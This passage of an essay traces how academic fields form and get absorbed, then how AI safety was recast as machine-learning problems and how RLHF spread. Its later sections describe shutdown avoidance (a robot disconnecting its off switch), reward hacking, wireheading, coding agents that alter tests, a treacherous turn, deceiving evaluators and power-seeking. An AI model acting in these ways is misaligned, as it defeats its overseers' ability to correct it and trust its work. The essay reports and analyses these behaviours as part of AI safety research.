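Ben-David and Collins (1966), in *Social factors in the origins of a new science*, asked why experimental psychology became established in Germany in the late nineteenth century and not in Britain or France, where people had similar ideas. Francis Galton, for example, was measuring mental abilities in London, but he lived on a private income and didn't need to make an occupation of it. Ben-David and Collins concluded that the ideas behind a new science usually exist for a long time in several places, but develop into a science only where someone can make a career of them.

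Many people in German physiology needed a career. The universities had created most of their physiology chairs within a short period and given them to fairly young men. If twenty universities each appoint a 35-year-old at about the same time, and all of them stay until 65, hardly any chairs fall vacant for nearly thirty years. Philosophy had more chairs and less competition for them, but scientists respected it less.

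Ben-David and Collins use the term "role hybridization" for applying the methods of one's old field to the questions of a new one. Their example is Wilhelm Wundt, a physiologist at Heidelberg who failed to get the chair there when Hermann von Helmholtz left in 1871. He then took chairs in philosophy, at Zurich in 1874 and Leipzig in 1875. A physiologist who made this move gained a post but risked his standing as a scientist, which he could protect by using laboratory methods to study philosophers' questions about the mind. Wundt opened his Leipzig laboratory in 1879, and his students could then hope for the same kind of job.

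The theory explains the rise of psychology laboratories better than psychology's emergence as a separate discipline. German experimental psychologists continued to hold chairs in philosophy for decades. In 1913 more than a hundred philosophers signed a petition against appointing more of them to these chairs, and Wundt himself opposed separating the two subjects. Gundlach (2012), who distinguishes psychology as a science from psychology as a discipline, gives more weight to the demand for teaching. In the nineteenth century psychology became a required topic in the examination for schoolteachers, which gave it a small but secure place in the philosophy faculties. It became a full discipline, with its own profession, only when people found new applications for it in the twentieth century. Careers mattered, but many of them depended on people outside the laboratory who wanted psychology taught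 or used.

### The phage group and its summer school

In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) traced who worked with whom among the scientists who helped found molecular biology by studying phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. He divided their history into four stages. At first, a few people share a view of what is worth studying but hardly work together. They become a network when they start exchanging results and recruiting others. A cluster forms when teachers and students gather at one or two institutions and think of themselves as a group. Eventually the students find jobs elsewhere and train their own students, and the group becomes a specialty with ordinary posts, meetings and journals.

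The phage group's central figure was Max Delbrück, a German physicist who came to the United States in 1937 on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship. He thought phages were simple enough to show how heredity works. In the early 1940s he began working with the biologists Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. They had trouble comparing results because every laboratory used its own viruses, so in 1944 Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on the same seven phages.

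A year later he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. Blue Skies and Bench Space, a history of cancer research, describes the course as an extremely successful attempt to convert visitors, or at least teach them to work with phages. Nearly every American molecular biologist can trace a line of teachers back to Delbrück, Luria or Hershey, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

Mullins's theory makes it hard to judge a field by whether it stays together, because the break-up of a close group may mean that it has succeeded or that, like most groups, it has failed. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* explains that a successful cluster cannot remain at one institution, because its students do well in their own right and the work outgrows the place. The glossary attributes the difference between success and failure to whether the group has a coherent research programme,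 which is easier to judge afterwards than in advance.

Mullins already knew the outcome when he drew up the stages, and he may have given the phage group too much credit. In 1967 the crystallographer John Kendrew objected to accounts that traced molecular biology to that group alone. The field also grew out of the work of British researchers who used X-rays to determine the shapes of large molecules. James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA in one of those researchers' laboratories, and only Watson had trained with the phage group.

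### Reputation and uncertainty

Theories based on jobs or networks don't explain why researchers in one field work to a common standard while those in another each set their own. Richard Whitley addressed this question in *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* (1984) by comparing many fields, from physics to management studies. The University of Copenhagen's *Social organization of knowledge* notes that he distinguished how a science orders its ideas from how it organises its people, and that the two need not match. For example, chemists use the same periodic table even if they work in different departments.

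Whitley treats scientists as working for reputation, because colleagues' opinions decide who gets posts and grants. He compares fields by how much their scientists depend on one another. A particle physicist cannot do an experiment without other people's detectors and results, and also has to persuade colleagues that the question is important. A management researcher can often choose their own question and method, and can seek approval from managers or sociologists if other management researchers aren't impressed.

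Whitley also asks how uncertain the work is. Researchers may doubt whether a technique gives reliable results, or disagree about which problems are worth solving. Where dependence is high and uncertainty low, as in physics, members can enforce a common standard. He calls management studies, where dependence is low and uncertainty high, a "fragmented adhocracy". A fragmented field should therefore be easy to absorb, since its members can earn their reputations in neighbouring fields and outsiders have little reason to defer to their judgement.

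This explains why the young operations researcher proved a theorem instead of spending months in a warehouse. It also explains the timing of the dispute over area studies. When a few committees control the money, researchers depend more on one another because they must convince the same few people that their problems matter. When the committees' money shrank, regional specialists lost that shared audience and needed their departments' approval again.

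Whitley's scheme is harder to use for forecasting. There is no agreed way to measure dependence or uncertainty, so analysts can easily infer from a field's fragmentation that its members depended little on one another. The scheme also describes conditions inside a field much better than it explains how a new field starts.

### Why departments outlast research problems

In *Chaos of Disciplines*, Andrew Abbott (2000) explains why the list of disciplines in American universities changed so little during the twentieth century, although scholars had been calling for interdisciplinary work since the 1920s. He attributes this stability to two arrangements that support each other. Across the country, departments hire people with degrees in their own subject. Within each university, the same departments run the undergraduate degrees, which bring in students and so justify employing the staff.

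Suppose a university replaces its sociology and political science departments with a department of democracy studies. Even if the teaching were excellent, its doctoral students would have to apply for jobs in sociology and political science departments elsewhere, whose members would wonder what the students had learned. School-leavers would not find the subject in other universities' prospectuses. The university would face these problems alone unless hundreds of others made the same change.

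Abbott has another reason to doubt that fields built around a problem can replace disciplines. There are far more problems than disciplines, and people lose interest in a problem when they solve it or when another seems more urgent. Researchers can apply a discipline's theories and methods to one problem after another. Research on a single problem tends to borrow these theories and methods, so it still needs the disciplines that produce them.

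Intellectual coherence seems to matter less than institutional form. *What are Academic Disciplines?* (Krishnan, 2009) lists six marks of a discipline: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories, a technical vocabulary, methods, and an institutional form such as departments and degrees. English literature has no unifying theory or method and no stable object of research, but it is widely accepted as a discipline. Cybernetics had a central theory, its own vocabulary and some impressive mathematics, but it disappeared from most universities. Krishnan suggests that institutional form may be the most important mark, because a discipline needs it to train its next generation.

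Abbott based his theory on American universities, mainly their social science departments, and it better explains why old disciplines last than how new ones get in. Computer science, for example, had no departments in 1950 and now has them almost everywhere. Krishnan notes that newer subjects such as information technology and management do well because they are useful to business and so attract students. The system of disciplines may also be less permanent than it looks, since Jacobs dates its dominance in its present form only to the end of the Second World War. He doesn't want to hasten its end, and in *Disciplines and Interdisciplinarity in Research Universities* (2013), a talk to the National Research Council, he stressed how open disciplines already are and how much research centres do to start conversations between them.

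*Chaos of Disciplines* is mostly about ideas, and its account of them fits area studies surprisingly well. Abbott argues that the social sciences keep returning to the same few oppositions rather than simply progressing, and that the side that wins an argument soon divides along the same line. In 1952 and again in 1996, political scientists complained that regional research had too little theory. By 2025 single-country studies had returned, and critics complained that too many of them were about nothing important.

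### Four conditions for an intellectual movement

Abbott's disciplines look almost impossible to change, but scholars do sometimes change them. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, explain how by treating such scholars as members of something like a social movement. They mean an organised, temporary effort to promote a programme of research or thought that other people in the field resist. Research that meets no resistance is ordinary science and doesn't need a movement. Their theory consists of four propositions, which Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, quotes in full:

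1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints about what they see as the main intellectual tendencies of the day.
2. It is more likely to succeed when its members can get key resources, such as research money, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more access it has to places where its members can have sustained contact with potential recruits.
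4. Its success depends on its members presenting their ideas in ways that appeal to the concerns of people already in the field.

The complaint comes first because joining a movement can damage a career, and Frickel and Gross doubt that anyone takes that risk purely to get ahead. Established scholars are best placed to take it. One of their examples is Harold Garfinkel, who disagreed with Talcott Parsons, the dominant American sociologist of the time, and started ethnomethodology, the study of how people make sense of everyday situations. Graduate departments and laboratories matter for recruitment because students spend years there. Members of a movement present their ideas partly by telling a story about its origin, such as George Miller's claim that cognitive science was conceived on 11 September 1956.

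Frickel and Gross drew on varied successes and failures, but their conditions are so broad that a historian could find some money, recruits and appealing language behind almost any field that did well. Frickel acknowledged this kind of problem in an interview with Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI. He said that case studies alone reveal little about the wider conditions that produce movements, and that he was still looking for a systematic way to identify movements across disciplines and decades. He said the theory was "still under development" as a guide to changing a field.

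Sociologists disagree about how much the quality of an idea matters to its success. Frickel told Muehlhauser that winning ideas are those whose champions organise support for them, and that a good new idea is necessary but not enough. The 2005 article goes further and attributes the acceptance of an idea as true to social processes, not to any truth it already had. Leydesdorff (2009), in *Scientific Communication and Cognitive Codification*, argues that properly understanding how the sciences are organised requires treating their intellectual content as a separate cause. Linear programming supports his argument, since it had energetic champions but companies also adopted it because it reduced glass waste.

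### What protest groups win

All these theories concern whether a field or its ideas became established. A patron also wants to know whether the field achieved its purpose, and the sociologist William Gamson devised a useful way to separate the two questions. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), he studied 53 American groups that had challenged the existing order between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions and reform societies. For each group, he asked whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained what the group sought for them.

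| | People gained what the group wanted | People did not gain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents accepted the group** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Opponents did not accept it** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

An employer co-opts a union by inviting its leaders to regular meetings but never raising wages, and pre-empts it by raising wages to keep the union out. Most of the 53 groups Gamson studied won both acceptance and real gains, or won neither, but 11 won only one, so acceptance is an unreliable sign of real gains.

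Gamson's explanations for success have held up less well than his categories. He thought a group's organisation and tactics made a large difference. Jack Goldstone re-analysed the same groups in 1980 and argued that their organisation mattered little, since many of them won when a war or other national crisis made concessions more likely.

Applying Gamson's categories to research fields is an analogy. He studied people who wanted votes, wages or an end to slavery, and some of them went to prison. *R5* (2023), a reader's online notes on the article by Frickel and Gross, lists four differences that Frickel and Gross saw between intellectual and social movements. Intellectual movements are smaller, seek more modest changes, usually risk only their members' professional reputations, and tend to have leaders who already have high status in their field.

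A more important difference here is that an employer can both recognise a union and raise wages, while a discipline can usually give a field only recognition. Dam safety science would be co-opted if engineering departments hired its researchers but nobody repaired the dams. It would be pre-empted if a government inspectorate repaired the dams while the engineers still ignored the field. The people living below the dams would much prefer pre-emption, though the researchers might not.

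### The theories and the four fields

None of these sociologists tried to forecast what would happen to operations research, cybernetics, cognitive science or area studies, and anyone who derives predictions from their theories now already knows the results. A poor fit is therefore more informative than a good one. Gamson's categories show only that a field can win acceptance without real gains, or real gains without acceptance, and do not predict which outcome a field will have.

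| Theory and prediction | Operations research | Cybernetics | Cognitive science | Area studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben-David and Collins:** a field takes root where people can make a career of it | Fits. Business and engineering schools offered posts, and academic work outlasted many company groups. | Fits. It had few posts of its own, and most programmes closed when their founders retired or died. | Partly fits. Over sixty universities set up programmes, but psychologists dominated the field's journal. | Fails. Thousands of specialists made careers, but nearly all in other disciplines. |
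| **Mullins:** a network gathers into a cluster of teachers and students, then spreads | Partly fits. Members of the wartime groups spread the work, but the armed forces had assembled those groups. | Partly fits. The Macy group never became a cluster. The Illinois laboratory did, and closed anyway. | Partly fits. A loose network lasted twenty years, then gained a journal and a society without gathering in one place. | Partly fits. Wartime analysts knew one another, but foundations then paid for centres on many campuses at once. |
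| **Whitley:** researchers follow whoever controls their reputations, and prefer work that colleagues can judge | Mostly fits. Referees could check theorems more easily than fieldwork, but analysts outside universities also wrote theory. | Fits. Members had their reputations in their own disciplines and stayed there. | Partly fits. Members answered to different disciplines, but the society and programmes lasted. | Fits. Departments regained power when the regional committees lost their money. |
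| **Abbott:** fields without control of hiring and undergraduate degrees depend on disciplines that have it | Partly fits. Mergers reduced control over hiring, but the journals and societies survived. | Partly fits. It had few degrees and dissolved, although its ideas applied to almost any problem. | Partly fits. Programmes with their own degrees lasted, but had no common curriculum. | Mostly fits. Departments decided who got posts, but centres without posts lasted for decades. |
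| **Frickel and Gross:** a movement needs eminent critics, resources, recruits and an appealing case | Fails at the start. Military demand launched it, not a complaint about academic ideas. | Fits. It had famous founders and a patron, but few places to train students, and its claims annoyed other scientists. | Fits. Miller and his colleagues had money, a journal and a case that appealed to psychologists. | Fits. It had ample money and recruits, but its case persuaded historians and anthropologists more than political scientists. |
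| **Gamson:** acceptance and real gains can come separately | Fits. The armed forces gave it both. Universities later accepted it, but it never won the influence on national policy that some leaders wanted. | Unclear. Disciplines used its methods without accepting it as a field, but its patron's hope of lasting communication failed. | Partly fits. Universities accepted the name, while cognitive neuroscience did most for the patron's original aim. | Unclear. Departments hired its specialists, but scholars disagree about how useful their advice was. |

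Cybernetics is the least helpful case for choosing between the theories, because almost all of them predict its decline. It does count against Abbott's expectation that portable knowledge will outlast knowledge tied to one problem, since the field declined even though the feedback loop was extremely portable. That portability may even have hurt the field, because engineers and therapists could use the idea without further help from cyberneticians.

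Area studies is a more revealing case. Ben-David and Collins were right that people need careers, but the Indonesia specialist had a career until a department ended it. Whitley and Abbott explain her case better, because who controlled the posts mattered more than how many there were. But neither of them would have expected the centres to survive so long. The centres lasted because the foundations and the government kept paying, the condition Frickel and Gross describe in their second proposition.

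Most of these theories assume that a field starts with scholars who want a place in the university, so they don't explain how operations research began. Blackett's scientists started their work because a military commander wanted his guns to hit more targets. A patron with an urgent use for the work can create a field before it has any critics to overcome or students to recruit. The theories become useful later, when the patron loses interest and the researchers need other employers.

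### When absorption counts as failure

Absorption is a failure by definition in two of the theories. Ben-David and Collins were explaining how a new science grows with an occupational role of its own, so a field whose members all return to their old occupations has failed by that standard. Abbott asks which fields become disciplines and remain disciplines, and an absorbed field has not done so. Failure in this sense does not mean that the work was poor. Abbott thinks research on particular problems is valuable but expects it to keep relying on the disciplines.

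Frickel and Gross tend toward the same view, because the success they explain is prestige and some institutional stability. But they also hold that every movement is temporary, so a movement could end because a discipline had accepted its programme. Most of the cases in the table fall between complete success and complete failure, a range that, according to *R5*, Frickel and Gross left for later research.

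Neither Mullins nor Whitley says whether a specialty should become a discipline or be absorbed into one. A specialty can do well inside a discipline, as phage research did inside biology, and Mullins regards the dispersal of the original group as a normal part of its growth. Whitley only describes how researchers control one another's work. But a field could pass through all of Mullins's stages, or gain a high degree of control over its members' reputations, without doing anything about the problem its patron paid it to solve.

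Only Gamson counts that result separately, so his categories are the most useful for deciding whether absorption has served a mission. Using them also requires stating what the mission was. Fremont-Smith paid for the Macy conferences so that scientists from different disciplines would learn to talk to one another, and by that standard cybernetics collapsed. Wiener wanted people to see that the same principle governs machines and animals. Engineers and neuroscientists now take much of this idea for granted, though few of them would call themselves cyberneticians.

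## How AI safety was restated as machine learning, 2000–2021

AI safety began with the question of how people could keep control of a machine more capable than themselves. The question belonged to no university department. In the 2000s the most prominent people working on it were Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, they made earlier speculation more rigorous by borrowing from decision theory. They treated an advanced AI as a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected value. Between 2016 and 2021, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which systems learn from data, restated much of the subject as problems they could test.

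### An agent that lets people switch it off

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised rational agents. One of its problems is how to design an agent that people can switch off.

Suppose a robot gets 10 points for cleaning an office, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press its off switch first. If it gets nothing when switched off, leaving the switch alone is worth 7 points on average. Disconnecting the switch takes 1 point of effort but guarantees the 10, which leaves 9, so the robot disconnects it. If the designer awards 20 points for being switched off, the robot does best by pressing the switch itself. If the award is exactly 10, the robot gets the same whether or not anyone presses the switch, so it no longer gains by disconnecting it. But it gains nothing by keeping the switch working either, so if the switch's cable lay across the floor, the robot would cut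 it to save a tenth of a point of effort.

A paper on this problem examined several proposals, found that none met every requirement, and called the problem "wide-open" in its abstract. David Krueger, then a machine learning student and now a professor, quoted the paper in an email that he reproduces in *Diary of a Doomer*, his 2026 series of posts about arguing with other AI researchers.

Machine learning researchers could do little with this research. They judge a new method largely by whether it beats earlier ones on a common measure, such as the percentage of images it labels correctly, and a proof about an idealised agent has no such score. They also could not run experiments on shutdown, because the learning systems of the time did not represent the possibility of being switched off. MIRI was not trying to produce experiments anyway. *What just happened?*, a retrospective essay by a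 researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, reports that MIRI's Nate Soares described its work in 2015 as the study of what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were far simpler. Some of this research reached workshops at AI conferences. But a doctoral student who specialised in it would have had the same difficulty as the Indonesia specialist, since the people deciding on her career could not judge her work.

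### "Overpopulation on Mars"

Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, in one of the leading groups in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He expected that the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. Most had not really thought about it. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

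Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject into the newspapers, which annoyed many AI researchers. Krueger recalls that Yoshua Bengio, one of his supervisors, blamed the worry on people reading too much science fiction. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger's colleagues dismissed even Stuart Russell, who had co-written the main AI textbook, as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that machine learning had displaced. Whitley's theory would predict this, because deep learning researchers depended on one another for their reputations, so an eminent outsider could do little to change their minds.

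### A list of accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, Amodei, Olah and four colleagues proposed a different way to discuss the subject. The six worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, in which a system does something harmful that its designer neither intended nor expected. An accident could happen because the designer had specified the wrong objective, because checking the right objective took too many resources, or because the system made bad decisions while learning or from poor data. Most of their examples involve an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They thought discussing superintelligence was unnecessary and tended to produce imprecise speculation.

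AI safety's patrons were close to this effort. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, supported one of the six, Paul Christiano. In their acknowledgements, the six also thank Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy. So some of the founders' allies helped to translate the subject into machine learning, and the discipline did not simply take it over against the founders' resistance.

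### Side effects

The founders feared that a powerful system with a harmless goal would wreck whatever its designers had forgotten to mention. In the 2016 paper, a robot has to carry a box across a room, and a vase stands in its way. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes four steps and earns 6 points, while the detour around the vase takes six steps and earns 4, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase. A 3-point penalty for breaking the vase would make the detour score higher, but the designer would also need a penalty for damaging everything else in the room.

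Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a robot for any change to a room's original state. The robot would then also resist changes that other people made, and might take away a cup of coffee someone had just put down. They also considered penalising influence, measured by how precisely the robot can control its surroundings. By that measure, a switch that cuts power to a million houses counts as very little influence, because it offers only one on-off choice. The penalty could also reward the robot for smashing a vase, because the robot would then no longer be able to break it later.

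They proposed testing such ideas in a simple simulated room, with the vases in different places each time. Other researchers built similar tests, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes one in which an agent has to reach its goal without doing anything irreversible. It also reports that inverse reward design, which treats the designer's stated reward as incomplete, avoids some side effects. But people who build these tests already know which changes are bad, while the founders worried about harmful changes nobody had thought of. As of 2026 there is no standard measure of harmful impact. Developers mostly restrict what an agent can reach and require a person to approve risky actions.

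### Reward hacking

Theorists had already studied "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its own reward. A capable agent might do this by coercing the people who hand out the reward. The office robot could instead close its eyes if it earns points for seeing no mess, or pour bleach down the drain if it earns points for using bleach. Amodei and colleagues argued that such failures had general causes, such as imperfect sensors, and were not just mistakes by careless designers, which made them a research problem.

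*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested an experiment with a "delusion box", which lets a simulated agent distort what it perceives. The agent passes if it still does the task in the world outside the box. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cited an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats.

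The boat in the video game could not coerce its programmer, but the 2016 paper does mention coercion. It also warns that a capable agent might recognise a "trip wire", a weakness that designers plant to catch cheating, and avoid it while cheating elsewhere. The experiment it proposed would not test either possibility. Of the five problems, reward hacking is the easiest to find in ordinary products in 2026. AI agents that write software sometimes alter the tests for their programs instead of fixing the programs, and no training method reliably prevents this.

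### Scalable oversight

Amodei and colleagues restated the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot judge as one of reducing how much human supervision the system needs. The office robot could ask the staff about every object before throwing it away, but nobody would buy a robot that did this. Instead, it has to learn from a few answers to throw away sweet wrappers but not phones.

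The simplest version of the experiment proposed by Amodei and colleagues uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent learns to balance a pole but sees its reward in only 10% of attempts, chosen at random. The experiment tests whether it learns nearly as fast as an agent that always sees the reward. In a harder version, an agent learning an Atari game chooses when to request its score. Amodei and colleagues noted that success would probably be useful for reinforcement learning whether or not it helped safety, which gave other researchers a reason to work on the problem.

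In both experiments the experimenter can look up the right answer. In the office example, the standard was how happy a user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That standard doesn't cover the founders' main concern, which was a plan so complicated that no amount of inspection would reveal its flaw. Around 2018 researchers made three proposals for supervising such plans, including debates between AI systems. *What just happened?* argues that their engineering work soon lost its connection to the proposals and became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train language models. Learning from a limited number of human judgements is therefore routine in 2026, but no one has solved how to supervise work that experts can't check.

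### Safe exploration

A system that learns by trial and error has to try things whose results it can't foresee. The founders feared that a sufficiently powerful system would make a mistake that nobody could undo. The office robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Amodei and colleagues point out that someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a book before buying a tiger, because the book is a safer way to learn.

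The restatement changed safe exploration least, because it was already a respectable research topic. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of the five problems. One approach they described was to let a system experiment freely within limits known to be safe. A small drone, for example, might experiment while flying high enough to leave time for a rescue. The paper added a call for varied simulated environments, with enough different dangers that an agent could not just memorise them. But researchers need a realistic simulator or limits they know to be safe, and they may have neither for a system with unfamiliar abilities.

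Large language models made the problem less urgent for a while because they first learn from existing text, without taking actions. It became urgent again when companies began training these models by trial and error to use computers. In 2026 the main protection is to keep the training separate from real websites and accounts, and it fails if a model in training can reach them.

### Distributional shift

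Distributional shift occurs when the conditions in which a system is used differ from those in which it was trained. The office robot may use harsh chemicals because they worked well on the factory floors where it trained, or may wash the first pet it meets with soap. In an August 2016 interview, published as Conn's *Transcript* (2016), Amodei recalled that speech recognition systems trained on clear recordings of American speakers performed terribly on accents and background noise.

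One remedy is to give more weight to training examples that resemble the conditions of use. If accented speech makes up 1% of the training recordings but 50% of what users say, each accented recording should count 50 times. This assumes that the same sounds still correspond to the same words, and a few unusual recordings can distort the result. Reweighting also cannot help if the training set has no accented speech. The goal of the proposed experiment was therefore to make the recogniser's stated confidence accurate at least, so that about 80% of the words it marked as 80% certain in noisy or accented speech would be correct.

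The founders had a more dangerous change of conditions in mind, the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until people can no longer correct it. Such a system would understand the new situation and exploit it, whereas a speech recogniser fails on an unfamiliar accent because it lacks information. Better calibration would therefore not prevent a treacherous turn. As of 2026, speech systems handle accents and noise much better, but researchers still cannot guarantee that a model that behaves well in training will also do so in new situations, or that it will behave the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested.

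### Recruits and respectability

Amodei gave two reasons for writing the paper. He wanted to bring together earlier research on accidents, which was scattered and mostly predated recent neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them "quite thought provoking", but believed researchers should for now study systems like those already built. He thought this would leave them better prepared if the more distant scenarios arose. Some of his concern came from ordinary failures, such as Google's photo software labelling people of colour as gorillas. The paper therefore partly restated the founders' worry and partly responded to problems that machine learning researchers had found for themselves.

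Respectability also mattered. Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and described the five problems as "minor issues today". In *[LINK] Concrete problems in AI safety*, a reader on the forum LessWrong liked that the robot's failures were nothing like the *Terminator* films, and thought some people might take them more seriously as a result. Krueger writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to make research on extinction more legitimate by grouping it with matters such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing.

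*Pragmatic AI Safety*, a later series of forum posts, makes the argument about recruits most clearly. It holds that research without agreed methods cannot absorb many people, while machine learning has proven ways of solving technical problems. Frickel and Gross thought a movement needs this kind of appeal to people already in a field.

### The 2021 list and what it left unsaid

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was a second attempt to reach the same readers, and two of its four authors had worked on the first. Hendrycks and colleagues divided the subject into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety meant using machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, such as cyberattacks. Side effects and reward hacking now came under alignment, and distributional shift mostly under robustness. Safe exploration no longer had its own section. *The Ethics of Advanced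 AI Assistants* (2024) notes that the 2021 paper defined safety more broadly, including monitoring and effects on larger systems.

The new list came closer to the founders' worry in one respect. In the section on monitoring, Hendrycks and colleagues discussed models that might deceive the people checking them, and gave the example of simulated organisms that evolved to play dead when an experimenter was testing them. But they justified the research mainly by citing familiar disasters, such as the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. They only briefly mentioned the possibility that an AI system would seek power.

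In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that this was deliberate, because the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). The post covers many of the same topics but gives existential risk as the motive. Its first topic, which is easy to miss in the academic paper, is how to stop models from seeking more power than they need, because a misaligned model "could permanently disempower humanity". Hendrycks and his co-author gave this topic their highest rating for importance and reported that only a handful of people were working on it.

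### Objections and polite indifference

Some sympathisers had objected to this kind of softening before either list appeared. When the Future of Life Institute published an open letter and a set of research priorities in 2015, Krueger emailed his research group that the priorities did not convey enough urgency. He suspected this was "a deliberate move to gain wider support". He wanted a radical change in what researchers worked on, and thought political change was even more important. The email is better evidence than his later recollections, because he wrote it before anyone knew how the strategy would turn out.

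A more technical disagreement concerned what advanced AI would be like. *What just happened?* reports that MIRI thought it was probably infeasible to align a very capable system built with existing methods. Christiano replied that such a system might need no new ideas about the nature of intelligence, so researchers should try to align the methods they already had. He was right about how AI would develop, since today's most capable systems are enlarged and refined neural networks, but that does not show that aligning them is feasible. Despite its doubts about existing methods, MIRI had a second research programme in 2016 on advanced machine learning systems, which it presented in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*.

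A later criticism, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), came from the opposite direction. It compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what the framework misses. For example, the framework's definition of an accident excludes cases where a company knowingly builds a system that harms people and the system works as planned.

Most machine learning researchers did not object. Krueger credits the 2016 paper and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. Strangers at conferences stopped mocking him. When he told them he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say "That's cool" and describe their own research on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult. Bengio came to think it was good for a few people to study the problem, but that other problems were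 more pressing.

Academics remained suspicious of AI safety even after they stopped ignoring it. Carlini, who co-wrote the 2021 list, reports in his 2025 essay *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that many reasonable researchers still dismiss even near-term dangers because predictions of doom sound like science fiction. An interpretability researcher told the publication Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among students, but compared academics' wariness to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

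Meanwhile, the term "AI safety" had broadened beyond its original meaning. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI safety institute, the other research director, Yarin Gal, described his own field as "AI safety" but not as "AI existential safety". Krueger explains that people had popularised the longer label because "AI safety" had become too broad.

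## Learning from human feedback becomes standard practice, 2017–2026

While the meaning of "AI safety" was broadening, one of the field's methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a routine part of machine learning. RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Safety researchers developed it because people can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define. Companies then adopted it to make language models follow instructions and hold a conversation. No other safety method has become so fully part of the discipline, and people who worked on AI safety at the time still disagree about whether that was a good thing.

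### How comparisons train a model

A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers usually first train it on good answers that people have written, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The model then writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Comparisons are easier to use than scores out of ten because two people may score the same answer differently.

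The developers next fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a number. They assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the rewards, here called a and b:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If the person did choose A, the reward model's loss (its error on that comparison) is:

loss = −ln P(A preferred)

If the reward model assigns a reward of 2 to the first answer and 1 to the second, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the first. If the person does, the loss is about 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the two rewards closer together or reverses their order. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same results, because only the difference matters.

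In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 1. Leaving the model unchanged earns an average reward of 1.5 with no penalty. Always giving the first answer earns 2 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 1.31. The best compromise is to give the first answer 73% of the time, for a reward of 1.73 and a penalty of 0.11, or 1.62 overall. If β were 0.2, the best compromise would be to give the first answer 99% of the time.

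Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only an estimate of what people like. If they train too hard against it, the language model finds answers that earn high rewards and that people dislike, which is another form of reward hacking. OpenAI researchers measured this effect in a project on summarising text. Yudkowsky, usually a severe critic of such research, was happy that they had foreseen the breakdown and measured it, according to a comment on *What just happened?*

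The penalty can't correct the human judges' own mistakes. A judge who misses a subtle error in a program will reward the program anyway. RLHF alone therefore does not solve scalable oversight, the problem of supervising work that people can't judge.

### From backflips to chatbots

Paul Christiano, one of the six who wrote the 2016 list of problems, saw RLHF as a first step towards solving that problem. Christiano (2023) recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that he first wrote about the approach in 2015, when most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. After joining OpenAI in 2017, he considered using software to imitate the human judge, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. In the paper that followed, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, without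 a formula defining a backflip.

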